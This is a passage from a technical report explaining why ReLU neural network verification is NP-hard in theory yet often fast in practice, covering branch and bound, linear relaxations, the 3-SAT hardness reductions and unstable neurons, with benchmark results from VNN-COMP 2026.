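# Why neural network verification can be fast in practice although it is NP-hard

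## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and how does a verifier do it?

Neural network verification is the field of computer science that tries to prove how a trained network behaves on every input in some region. Testing can find mistakes, but it can't show what the network does on untested inputs, and even a region of two real-valued inputs contains infinitely many of those. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a rule, and either proves that the network obeys the rule everywhere in the region or returns an input that breaks it. Much of the interest comes from people who want to use networks in aircraft, vehicles and power grids. The field has held a yearly contest since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round, which compared thirteen programs on about 3,600 problems.

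*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that neural network verification is NP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The same paper also solved a good number of cases that engineers cared about. To see how both can be true, we need to know what a verifier receives, what it returns and what it does in between.

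### Networks, specifications and answers

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and passes every resulting number through an activation function. With the input x as a₀, the hidden layers compute

zᵢ = Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, then aᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ),

and the last layer returns y = W a + b without an activation function. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z). A ReLU neuron therefore has two phases: active, where it passes z on unchanged, and inactive, where it outputs 0. Without the ReLUs the whole network would collapse into a single linear formula plus a constant, and verification would be easy. The trouble comes from the kink at zero.

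A specification consists of an input region and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. The most common kind concerns image robustness. An image classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. For a photograph that the network classifies correctly, the region contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the photograph's by at most a small ε, and the output condition is that the correct class still has the highest score. One benchmark in the 2026 contest uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images with 3,072 numbers each, and an ε of 2/255, which is two steps on the usual brightness scale.

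The other standard example is a rule for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers tried replacing a lookup table of over two gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each network has five inputs (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one score for each possible piece of advice. The network recommends the advice with the lowest score. One of the rules that Katz and colleagues checked covers a head-on encounter. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about three and a half degrees) of straight ahead, and flying towards the aircraft, and both are flying faster than roughly 960 feet per second. For every input in this region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

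An instance consists of one network and one specification. The specification holds if no input in the region breaks the output condition. It is violated if there is a counterexample, which is an input in the region that breaks the condition. Many authors write "unsat" when the specification holds and "sat" when it is violated, because their programs search for a counterexample. Given enough time, a complete verifier always gives the correct one of these two answers, while an incomplete verifier may also answer "unknown".

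Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, add a layer to the network that computes the output minus the specification's threshold, then minimise this difference over the input region. If the minimum is positive, the specification holds by that margin. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. For image classifiers, the difference is the correct class's score minus a rival's, with one minimisation per rival (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*). An incomplete verifier typically computes only a lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive, the specification holds, but if it is negative, the result is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

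Most verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers run networks in rounded arithmetic. Very close to the threshold, the two can give different results, so a verifier's answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. The contest's organisers now rerun every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment, which makes the verdict reproducible, but they admit that it still depends on that environment. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in their program for speed, and acknowledged that they lose a strict guarantee as a result.

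### NP, NP-hard and the worst case

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that one can check efficiently, however long it took to find. Deciding whether a property of a ReLU network has a counterexample is in NP, because one can check a proposed counterexample by running it through the network once and looking at the output. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that always exists when the property holds. A problem is NP-hard if one can efficiently translate every problem in NP into it. An efficient method for one NP-hard problem would therefore give an efficient method for every problem in NP, including many scheduling and logic puzzles for which decades of effort have produced none. A problem is NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard.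 Most researchers believe that no efficient method for such problems exists, though nobody has proved it.

An NP-hardness result concerns the worst case over all instances, including those contrived to be difficult. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every complete verifier must exceed any polynomial time limit on some instances, but the theorem doesn't establish how many such instances there are or how to recognize them. It also concerns how running time grows with network size, so it can't be used to predict how long it takes to verify a particular network of 300 neurons. Programs for other NP-hard problems, especially logic solvers, have long handled large practical inputs. Katz and colleagues expected neural network verification to be similar, with poor performance in the worst case but often quite reasonable performance in practice.

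### From 2^N patterns to a search tree

An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU neuron is active or inactive. Once the pattern is fixed, each active neuron copies its input and each inactive one outputs 0, so every layer is a linear map plus a constant, and the layers combine into a single map of the same form, y = Ax + d. The pattern also restricts x, because the input z to each neuron must satisfy z ≥ 0 if the neuron is active and z ≤ 0 if it is inactive. These conditions are linear inequalities in x. The verifier therefore has to minimise a linear expression under linear inequalities, which is a linear program that standard software solves efficiently. If no input in the region produces the pattern, the inequalities contradict each other, and the software detects this.

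So a complete verifier could solve one linear program for each pattern. A network with N neurons has up to 2^N patterns, which for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network is about 2 × 10^90. This number is a problem in practice too. Katz and colleagues encoded each ReLU as a plain either-or choice and tried general-purpose logic solvers on eight simple problems about ACAS Xu networks. Two well-known solvers, Z3 and CVC4, solved none of them within four hours per problem. The researchers' own program, Reluplex, solved seven in under ten seconds each and the eighth in 93 seconds.

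Verifiers avoid checking every activation pattern by using branch and bound. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and its early competitors were all versions of this method. The verifier starts with the whole region and computes a lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is above the threshold, the specification holds and the verifier stops. It also tries concrete inputs, and stops if one of them violates the condition. Otherwise, it splits the instance into two cases and treats each in the same way. Whenever a case's bound is above the threshold, the verifier drops that case without checking any of the activation patterns in it. Dropping a case after k neuron choices can eliminate 2^(N−k) patterns at once.

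Reluplex proved that the head-on rule holds on all 42 networks tested. On average, it made about 1,240 splits per network, and its deepest chain contained 22 nested choices out of a possible 300. How much of the tree the search can skip depends on how tight the bounds are.

Interval bounds are the quickest to compute. The verifier starts with a lower and an upper limit for every number in one layer. To find the lowest value that z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b could take in the next layer, it uses the lower limit of aⱼ wherever the weight wⱼ is positive and the upper limit wherever wⱼ is negative. For the highest value, it does the reverse. If z lies between l and u, the neuron's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and the verifier uses these limits for the next layer. If l is positive, the neuron is active everywhere in the region, and if u is at most 0, it is inactive everywhere. In both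 cases the neuron is called stable, and the search never has to split on it. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is unstable. In many instances only a minority of neurons are unstable, for reasons explained later.

Intervals are fast but wasteful, because they treat the neurons of a layer as if each could pick its own input. Linear relaxation keeps track of the connection. Stable neurons are already linear. For an unstable neuron with output h, the verifier replaces the kinked graph of the ReLU by the smallest triangle that contains it:

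h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities come from the two linear pieces of the ReLU, and the third comes from the straight line joining its end points at l and u. All three are linear, so the lowest output they allow is again the answer to a linear program. That answer is never above the true minimum, but it can be below it, because the triangle contains points that the real neuron never reaches. The leading verifiers avoid solving a full linear program at every step. They bound each unstable neuron with one line above and one below, then substitute these lines backwards, layer by layer, until the bound on the output is expressed in terms of the inputs alone. Graphics processors can do this for many cases in parallel.

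SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program entered in the 2026 contest, shows roughly how much a verifier can settle without splitting. It searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds, and stops if neither settles the instance. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, settled 3,164. SuperSimple found most of the counterexamples (1,007 to the winner's 1,182) but only about a quarter of the proofs (544 to 1,982). The proof count probably understates what linear bounds can do, because the people who built several of the benchmarks had removed the instances that such bounds could already prove. The judges also rejected 14 of SuperSimple's answers.

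When the bounds do not suffice, a verifier can split the problem into cases in two ways. In neuron splitting, it picks an unstable neuron and considers z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. In each case the triangle shrinks to a single line, which removes that neuron's error. The added inequality can also show that other neurons are active or inactive. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give a small network with the neurons ReLU(2x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₂ ≥ 0. Making the first inactive forces x₁ ≤ 0, so the second is inactive too, but making the second inactive leaves the first undecided. In Reluplex, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. The search must end because no unstable neuron is left after at most N nested choices.

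In input splitting, the verifier divides the input region, for instance by halving the range of one input, and computes new bounds for each part. Smaller parts give tighter bounds at every neuron, but the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every range once divides a five-input region into 32 parts and a 3,072-pixel region into 2^3072. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

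### Three neurons, worked through

Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ both range from −1 to 1, and let the network compute y = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ from three ReLU neurons.

| Neuron | z, before the ReLU | Range of z | Phase | Range of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ + x₂ + 3 | 1 to 5 | active | 1 to 5 |
| h₂ | x₁ − x₂ | −2 to 2 | unstable | 0 to 2 |
| h₃ | x₁ + x₂ − 3 | −5 to −1 | inactive | 0 |

The interval bounds show that h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 2, so y = h₁ − h₂ is at least 1 − 2 = −1. No input brings y near −1. The two extremes can't occur together, because h₁ equals 1 only when both inputs are −1, and h₂ equals 2 only when x₁ is 1.

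The relaxation does better. Only h₂ needs a triangle, with l = −2 and u = 2, and its upper edge is h₂ ≤ 2(z + 2)/4 = z/2 + 1. Since h₂ enters y with a minus sign, the upper edge is the one that matters:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 3) − ((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1) = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 + 2.

This is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where it equals 0. The improvement over the interval bound of −1 comes entirely from the sloped edge. Reluplex used a looser relaxation with a flat upper bound, h₂ ≤ u, which would give −1 again. The actual network outputs y = 1 on the input (−1, −1), so the true minimum lies between 0 and 1.

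The verifier now splits on h₂. In the inactive case, x₁ ≤ x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂ + 3. In the active case, x₁ ≥ x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = 2x₂ + 3. The minimum is 1 in both cases, so the true minimum of y is 1.

What a verifier has to do therefore depends on the specification. The relaxation proves "y is at least −0.5" without any split. Proving "y is at least 0.5" takes one split, so the verifier checks two cases instead of the eight activation patterns that three neurons could have, six of which never occur in this region. "y is at least 1.5" is false, and the verifier finds the counterexample (−1, −1) as soon as it runs the network on the relaxation's lowest point.

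Input splitting also proves "y is at least 0.5", but it needs two cuts and three boxes where neuron splitting needed one split. The verifier first cuts the region at x₁ = 0. On the right half, the triangle has l = −1 and u = 2 and gives y ≥ 2/3, which is enough. The left half gives only y ≥ 1/3, so the verifier cuts it again at x₂ = 0. In the upper part, h₂ is inactive and y is at least 2. The lower part gives a bound of exactly 0.5. One neuron split also proves "y is at least 1", but a verifier that only cuts boxes would never finish. A square box of side s in the corner at (−1, −1) has the relaxed bound 1 − s/2, which is below 1 however small the box is. This seldom matters when the network has five inputs and the property holds by a comfortable margin.

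### The theorem and the instance

The ACAS Xu rules make up 186 instances. In 2017 they took from seconds to days to check, and some never finished. In 2026 three programs settled all of them on the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

Another benchmark in the same contest suggests the opposite. It uses six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, and the best program settled 38 of its 60 instances. The proposer chose those 60 to cover a wide range of difficulty, so the score doesn't show how hard a typical image is. For each network, he found some images that α,β-CROWN settled in under ten seconds and others that it could not settle in a thousand seconds, even though the weights, the number of neurons and ε were the same. Of all 60,000 instances he tried, about 5% ran out of time.

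NP-hardness is a property of a whole class of instances, and the hardest ones are enough to establish it. Someone certifying a controller or a classifier has one network and a few specifications, and needs to know how long those will take to verify. They can't work that out from the size of the network or from the NP-hardness theorem.

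## What has been proved about the worst case?

Katz and colleagues proved NP-hardness by showing how to turn any logic puzzle of a certain kind into a ReLU network and a specification, so that the specification has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This construction also shows what a provably hard family of instances looks like, which helps in judging how relevant the theorem is to the networks people train.

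### From a logic formula to a network

The puzzle, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes every clause true. Each clause is three literals joined by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation, so a clause is true if at least one of its literals is. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so the recipe proves that verification is NP-hard.

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network, which complexity theorists call gadgets, do the logic. The negation gadget computes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1. The clause gadget takes the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ of its literals and computes

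c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU receives 1 and the clause outputs 0. If one literal is 1, the ReLU receives 0 and the clause outputs 1. If two or three literals are 1, the ReLU receives a negative number and still outputs 0, so the clause outputs 1 rather than 2 or 3. A linear formula could not cap the sum like this. The conjunction gadget adds the clause outputs, so with m clauses the total is m exactly when every clause is true.

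Take the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃). Its network computes

c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

c₂ = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1),

and the output c₁ + c₂. On the input (1, 0, 0), which makes x₁ true and the others false, both clauses output 1 and the total is 2, so this assignment solves the formula. On (1, 0, 1) the second clause is false and the total is 1. If the specification demands that the output never equals 2, its counterexamples among the inputs made of zeros and ones are precisely the solutions.

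But the network also accepts every number between 0 and 1. On (½, ½, ½) it outputs 2 as well. The same happens with any formula, because setting every variable to ½ makes every literal ½, so the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause outputs 1. Without a further gadget, every formula would seem to have a solution. The input region can't exclude ½, because linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between.

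Katz and colleagues therefore added a unit for each input that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε. They required its output to lie between 0 and ε, and assumed this would force x to within ε of 0 or 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that it doesn't. At x = 2ε both ReLUs output 0, which is in the permitted range, and every other x between 0 and 1 passes as well. The input with ½ everywhere passes too, so the reduction as printed makes every formula look solvable.

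Their replacement computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals |x − ½| − ½. This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else, so requiring an output of exactly 0 does the job. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired their own unit differently. An independent proof by Ruan and colleagues had a related fault. They let every negative number stand for "false", but this breaks down under addition: −3 and −1 are both negative, while 2 − 3 and 2 − 1 have different signs. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the theorem itself, and with the repaired unit it stands.

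### One hidden layer is enough

The repaired network has several layers and an extra output for each variable, so one might hope that shallower networks with a single output are easier. In the longer version of their work, Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, dashed that hope by folding all the gadgets into one hidden layer:

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sum of the literals in clause j).

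The input region is the box in which every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Each bracket equals |xᵢ − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1, so with n variables the first sum is at most n/2. The second sum is never negative, and it is 0 only if the literals of every clause add up to at least 1. So y reaches n/2 exactly at the solutions of the formula, and the specification "y stays below n/2" fails if and only if the formula has a solution. This specification is about as simple as possible, with a box of inputs and one threshold on one output.

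A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLU neurons, which makes eight for the example:

y = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

The threshold is now 1.5. Here is how the different constructions treat four inputs:

| Input | Solves the formula? | c₁ + c₂ (target 2) | Passes the 2017 units? | Passes the repaired units? | y, one hidden layer (target 1.5) |
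|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | yes | 2 | yes | yes | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 0) | no | 1 | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | no | 1 | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| (½, ½, ½) | not an assignment | 2 | yes | no | 0 |

Sälzer and Lange also restricted the network in other ways. Verification remains NP-hard if all weights and biases come from just three values (a negative number, zero and a positive number), and also if every neuron has at most two inputs with non-zero weights. These proofs use more than one hidden layer. They conclude that researchers are unlikely to find a practically relevant class of networks and specifications that can be verified in polynomial time.

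The proofs don't support a conclusion that strong. The restrictions limit the number of layers, outputs, connections and weight values, but none of them limits how the neurons behave over the input region. Verification does take polynomial time under another restriction in the same paper, which allows at most k ReLU neurons for some fixed k. A verifier can then solve one linear program for each of the 2^k activation patterns, and the running time is exponential only in k, however many inputs the network has.

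### Why a violation has a short proof

Katz and colleagues argued that the search for a counterexample is in NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once. Sälzer and Lange found that this argument is also missing a step. Inputs are real numbers, and the argument doesn't show that, when counterexamples exist, at least one has few enough digits to be written down in polynomial time.

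They closed the gap by guessing the activation pattern instead, which takes one bit per ReLU neuron. Given the right pattern, only a linear program remains. By a standard theorem, a linear program that has a solution also has one whose values are fractions with a polynomial number of digits. This gives the missing bound, so every violated specification has a counterexample of polynomial length. The argument covers any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces.

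Nobody knows of a similar guarantee for specifications that hold. Deciding whether a specification holds is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has an efficiently checkable proof. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show this even for networks with four neurons per hidden layer in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. If every specification that holds had a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. Branch and bound produces its whole search tree as the proof, with a bound for every case it dropped, and this tree can have exponentially many branches.

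This asymmetry is in the length of the evidence and implies little about the time needed to find it. A program that always decided quickly whether a counterexample exists would decide just as quickly whether the specification holds, because it holds exactly when no counterexample exists.

### Approximate answers are hard too

Accepting a good estimate instead of the exact worst output doesn't remove the difficulty, as the network with one hidden layer shows. Suppose each clause contains three different variables and the formula has no solution. For any input in the box, we can round each xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1 and call the distance it moves δᵢ. The first sum in y is then n/2 minus the total of the δᵢ.

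The rounded input is an assignment, so it makes all three literals of some clause false. At the original input, those literals equal the δᵢ of their variables, so this clause subtracts at least 1 minus those three δᵢ. Altogether,

y ≤ n/2 − (sum of all δᵢ) − 1 + (sum of the clause's three δᵢ) ≤ n/2 − 1.

The largest output is therefore n/2 if the formula has a solution and at most n/2 − 1 if it has none. Any method that estimates the maximum with an error below ½ can tell these cases apart and so solve 3-SAT. When the specification holds, it holds with a margin of at least 1, so the hard instances don't depend on a tiny gap between output and threshold. The margin can still be small relative to the range of outputs, because the range grows with the formula while the margin need not.

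Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for the robustness radius, the size of the smallest input change that alters the network's prediction. They measured size by adding up the changes to all the inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate this radius to within a factor of 0.99 ln n on every network, where n is the number of neurons. Fast methods can still compute a radius within which the prediction is certain not to change, but they can't guarantee that this radius is close to the true one on every network.

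### One small block applied many times

When a neural network controls a vehicle, its output changes the vehicle's state, which then becomes its next input, so a safety question about a minute of driving involves many passes through the same network. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm study a simplified version of this loop, xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ), where the state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1 and N is a fixed ReLU network with four neurons in each hidden layer. They ask whether any starting state in one box leads to a state in another box, which can represent the forbidden region.

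They prove that such a block can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time. Two of the four numbers hold the tape in their digits. Each number is written in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. A number whose first digit is 1 lies between ¼ and ½, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between ¾ and 1. The gap between these ranges is essential, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and can't jump from one value to another at a single point. In the gap it has room to climb:

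lead(x) = 1 + 8 ReLU(x − ½) − 8 ReLU(x − ¾)

is 1 on the lower range and 3 on the upper one. Subtracting it from 4x removes the first digit. For example, 7/16 has the base-4 digits 1 and 3. The network reads lead = 1 and computes 4 × 7/16 − 1 = ¾, whose only digit is 3, then reads lead = 3 and is left with 0.

As in the 3-SAT network, real inputs can break the logic. Most numbers in the starting box have some invalid digit, meaning one other than 1 or 3, and nothing limits what the imitation does with them. Whenever the network is about to read an invalid digit, the fourth number of the state rises above 0, and it can never fall again. For instance, the starting value ⅛ has first digit 0, so the fourth number rises to ½ at once. The forbidden region requires the fourth number to be 0, so no trajectory that has read an invalid digit can enter it.

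The difficulty of the question then depends on how many times the block may run. If the limit T can't exceed the length of the instance's description (that is, T is given in unary), the question is NP-complete. The same holds for a single pass through a width-4 network, since one can stack the copies of the block into one deep network. A companion paper, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), also proves NP-completeness at width 4 for networks with a single input, a case this report returns to when discussing the role of input dimension.

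If T is written in binary, thirty digits are enough to allow a billion steps, and the question becomes NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP except that checking a proof may take exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time whether or not P = NP. With no limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable, meaning that no program, and so no complete verifier, can answer it correctly in every case. A complete verifier always exists for a single pass, though it may be slow.

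Bournez and colleagues find that even estimating the worst output to within any fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable under the same three limits. The outputs here lie between 0 and 1, so an error of ¼ is a quarter of the full range.

Bournez and colleagues also extend NP-completeness beyond ReLU, to smooth activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid and GELU. Whether any program can decide some exact questions about these functions depends on unproved hypotheses, so they allow a tolerance δ. The verifier must report a violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and must report safety if every output stays more than 2δ away. It may assume that one of these two cases applies, which is why the problem is called a promise problem. Even with a numerical tolerance, which real verifiers have anyway, the problem is NP-complete for networks of width 6, both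 for a single pass and for loops with T in unary. In the proof, four neurons approximately copy the state and the other two imitate a ReLU.

The construction relies on stretching distances. Removing a digit multiplies a number by 4, so a small error becomes 4^k times larger after k steps. Bournez and colleagues believe that a block that never increases distances would avoid the two upper levels of difficulty, but they have not proved it.

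### What this means for a single instance

Unless P = NP, no verifier is fast on every instance, even if it only has to handle shallow networks, narrow networks or networks with very few distinct weights. A single instance can't be hard in this sense, because for any one network and specification, either a program that just prints "holds" or one that just prints "violated" gives the right answer immediately.

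An NP-hard collection can consist almost entirely of easy instances. Adding the networks built from 3-SAT formulas to a collection of networks that are all trivial to verify makes the enlarged collection NP-hard, even if the additions make up one in a billion networks at every size. Many of the additions are also easy. In the worked example, six of the eight assignments solve the formula, so a verifier that tried a few corners of the box would almost certainly find a counterexample.

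Sälzer and Lange remark that practical networks easily meet the requirements of their hardness proofs. That is true of the requirements on layers and weight values, but a network can meet them without computing anything like a 3-SAT formula. Two other features of the constructed networks matter for verification: every coefficient was chosen by hand so that the neurons encode clauses, and the input region is so large that the bounds don't help decide the answer.

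In the network with one hidden layer, the values entering the first 2n neurons range from −½ to ½, and those entering the clause neurons range from −2 to 1 (again with three different variables per clause), so every neuron is unstable. The linear relaxation is just as uninformative, because its first upper bound on y is exactly n/2 for every formula, solvable or not. Its upper edges allow each pair of neurons for an input xᵢ to contribute ½ wherever xᵢ lies, and when every input is ½, no clause subtracts anything. Splitting on neurons then amounts to the textbook backtracking search for 3-SAT. Each split on one of the neurons for xᵢ decides whether xᵢ lies above or below ½, which is equivalent to guessing whether the variable is true. Once the guesses make all three literals of some clause false, the bound falls to n/2 − 1 and the verifier can drop the case.

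Trained networks need not be like this, because nobody chooses their weights to encode clauses. A robustness specification also usually allows only small changes to each input, so the bounds often determine whether many neurons are active or inactive before any splitting. Bournez and colleagues concede that their worst-case analysis doesn't by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. They say the number of unstable neurons governs how complete verifiers perform in practice, but leave open how the worst case depends on that number.

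## Why does the number of unstable neurons matter more than the size of the network?

A verifier that splits on neurons only has to split on unstable ones, so the size of its search tree depends on the number of unstable neurons, U. The total number of neurons, N, mostly affects how long each step takes.

If a network has 1,000 neurons but only 20 are unstable, a verifier only has to split on those 20. Each split fixes one of them, so after at most 20 nested splits only a linear program is left. The tree therefore has at most 2^20 leaves, about a million, compared with the 2^1000 (about 10^301) activation patterns that 1,000 neurons could have in principle. A verifier that settled a thousand leaves per second would finish the largest possible tree in under 18 minutes. Splitting can't make a stable neuron unstable, because each case covers part of the same region and the old bounds stay valid.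 Adding an unstable neuron doubles the maximum number of leaves, while adding a stable one only makes each linear program slightly larger.

The same argument extends the polynomial-time result for networks with at most k ReLU neurons to larger networks in which at most k neurons are unstable. Interval bounds can confirm this condition before the search begins. The extension does not help with the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, because all their neurons are unstable.

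Small input regions tend to keep the number of unstable neurons, U, low. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the input z of a first-layer neuron can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. With ε = 0.1 and a sum of 4, z changes by at most 0.4, so the neuron is unstable only if z is within 0.4 of zero for the original image.

The tree can have at most 2^U leaves, but it may have far fewer. In the example, if the bounds settled every case after eight splits, the tree would have 256 leaves, and if they settled the whole instance at the start, the verifier would not need to split. A small maximum is a useful guarantee, but a large one is almost no help in predicting how long a verifier will take.

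### Five classifiers of handwritten digits

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how verification time relates to these counts. Their program, MIPVerify, turns an instance into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output h, it adds a switch a and the inequalities

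h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Each unstable neuron gets a binary switch a. Setting a = 1 forces the neuron's output h to equal its input z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. Stable neurons need no switch. A commercial solver then branches on the switches, which amounts to neuron splitting.

The researchers ran MIPVerify on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each image had a time limit of 20 minutes. They also counted how many of the nine wrong digits the bounds could rule out in advance. If the highest possible score of one digit is below the lowest possible score of another, the first digit can't be the network's answer for any allowed change to the image, so the verifier can ignore it.

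The five networks came from either adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack, or certified training, which uses provable bounds. A later section covers the effects of certified training.

| Network | Training | ReLU neurons | Unstable, mean | Wrong digits ruled out, mean | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
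| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Two hidden layers | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer | certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took 39 times as long to verify as the other. Tjeng and colleagues call this two orders of magnitude, which overstates their averages. The true ratio is probably above 39, though, because about 3% of the images hit the time limit on the slower network. Size is also a poor predictor of verification time in the rest of the table. The network with 48,064 neurons took about a seventh as long as the one with 500.

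The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain verification time either. The 500-neuron network was the slowest to verify, although it had slightly fewer unstable neurons than the large convolutional one. The bounds for the 500-neuron network had ruled out none of the nine wrong digits, so the solver had to consider all nine. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that verification time rises with both the number of unstable neurons and the number of digits not ruled out. This is a correlation across only five networks, trained in different ways, so it can't separate the two causes.

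The solver can need far fewer linear programs than the bound of 2^U. On the slower twin, 546 unstable neurons give an upper bound of about 10^164 leaves, but the solver needed no branching for at least half of the images. It explored 201 nodes at the 90th percentile and 20,195 at the 99th, and the largest tree within the time limit had 50,360 nodes. On the faster twin, it settled over 95% of the images without branching.

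In another test, Tjeng and colleagues kept the faster of the two networks and its specifications but computed the bounds as if the input could be any image, not just one close to the original. The average search time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the average number of search nodes rose from 2 to 650. Looser bounds leave more neurons unstable but also loosen the relaxation, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of U. Still, network size can't explain the slowdown, because the network was the same.

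These times are out of date, since they come from eight processor cores and a 2017 solver. More recent work still finds large differences in U on networks of fixed size. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns rules that relate two executions, reports averages of 17, 36, 83 and 406 unstable neurons out of 2,068 under four experimental settings.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case, using networks constructed so that the correct answer is already known. In one family, the first layers produce the same values for every input in the region, so the rest of the network has no unstable neurons, however deep and wide it is. All four verifiers that could read these networks solved all five instances, in about four to six seconds on average.

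### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

Trained networks differ in their weights and margins as well as in their number of unstable neurons, so comparing them can't establish that unstable neurons cause long running times. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, came closer to an experiment with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons but compute exactly the same output for every input.

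Suppose a neuron's input z lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always active. Relusplitter picks a number inside this range, say 4.5, and replaces the neuron by three:

p = ReLU(z − 4.5), q = ReLU(4.5 − z), h = ReLU(p − q + 4.5).

At most one of p and q is above zero, so p − q equals z − 4.5, and h equals ReLU(z) as before. But z − 4.5 ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, and 4.5 − z from −2.5 to 1.5, so two unstable neurons replace a stable one. The rewritten network also has an extra layer, which leaves the values of the untouched neurons unchanged.

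The rewriting also loosens the linear relaxation. At z = 4.5, p and q are both 0, but their triangles let each take any value from 0 to 0.94 independently. The relaxed value of h can lie anywhere between 3.56 and 5.44, although the true value is 4.5, and this error carries over to later layers.

The verifier might slow down only because of the extra neurons and the extra layer, so Li and Nguyen built a control of the same size for each instance. The control replaces the neuron with the sum of ReLU(sz) and ReLU((1 − s)z), where s is between 0 and 1. The sum is again ReLU(z), but both parts have the same phase as the original neuron, so a stable neuron becomes two stable ones.

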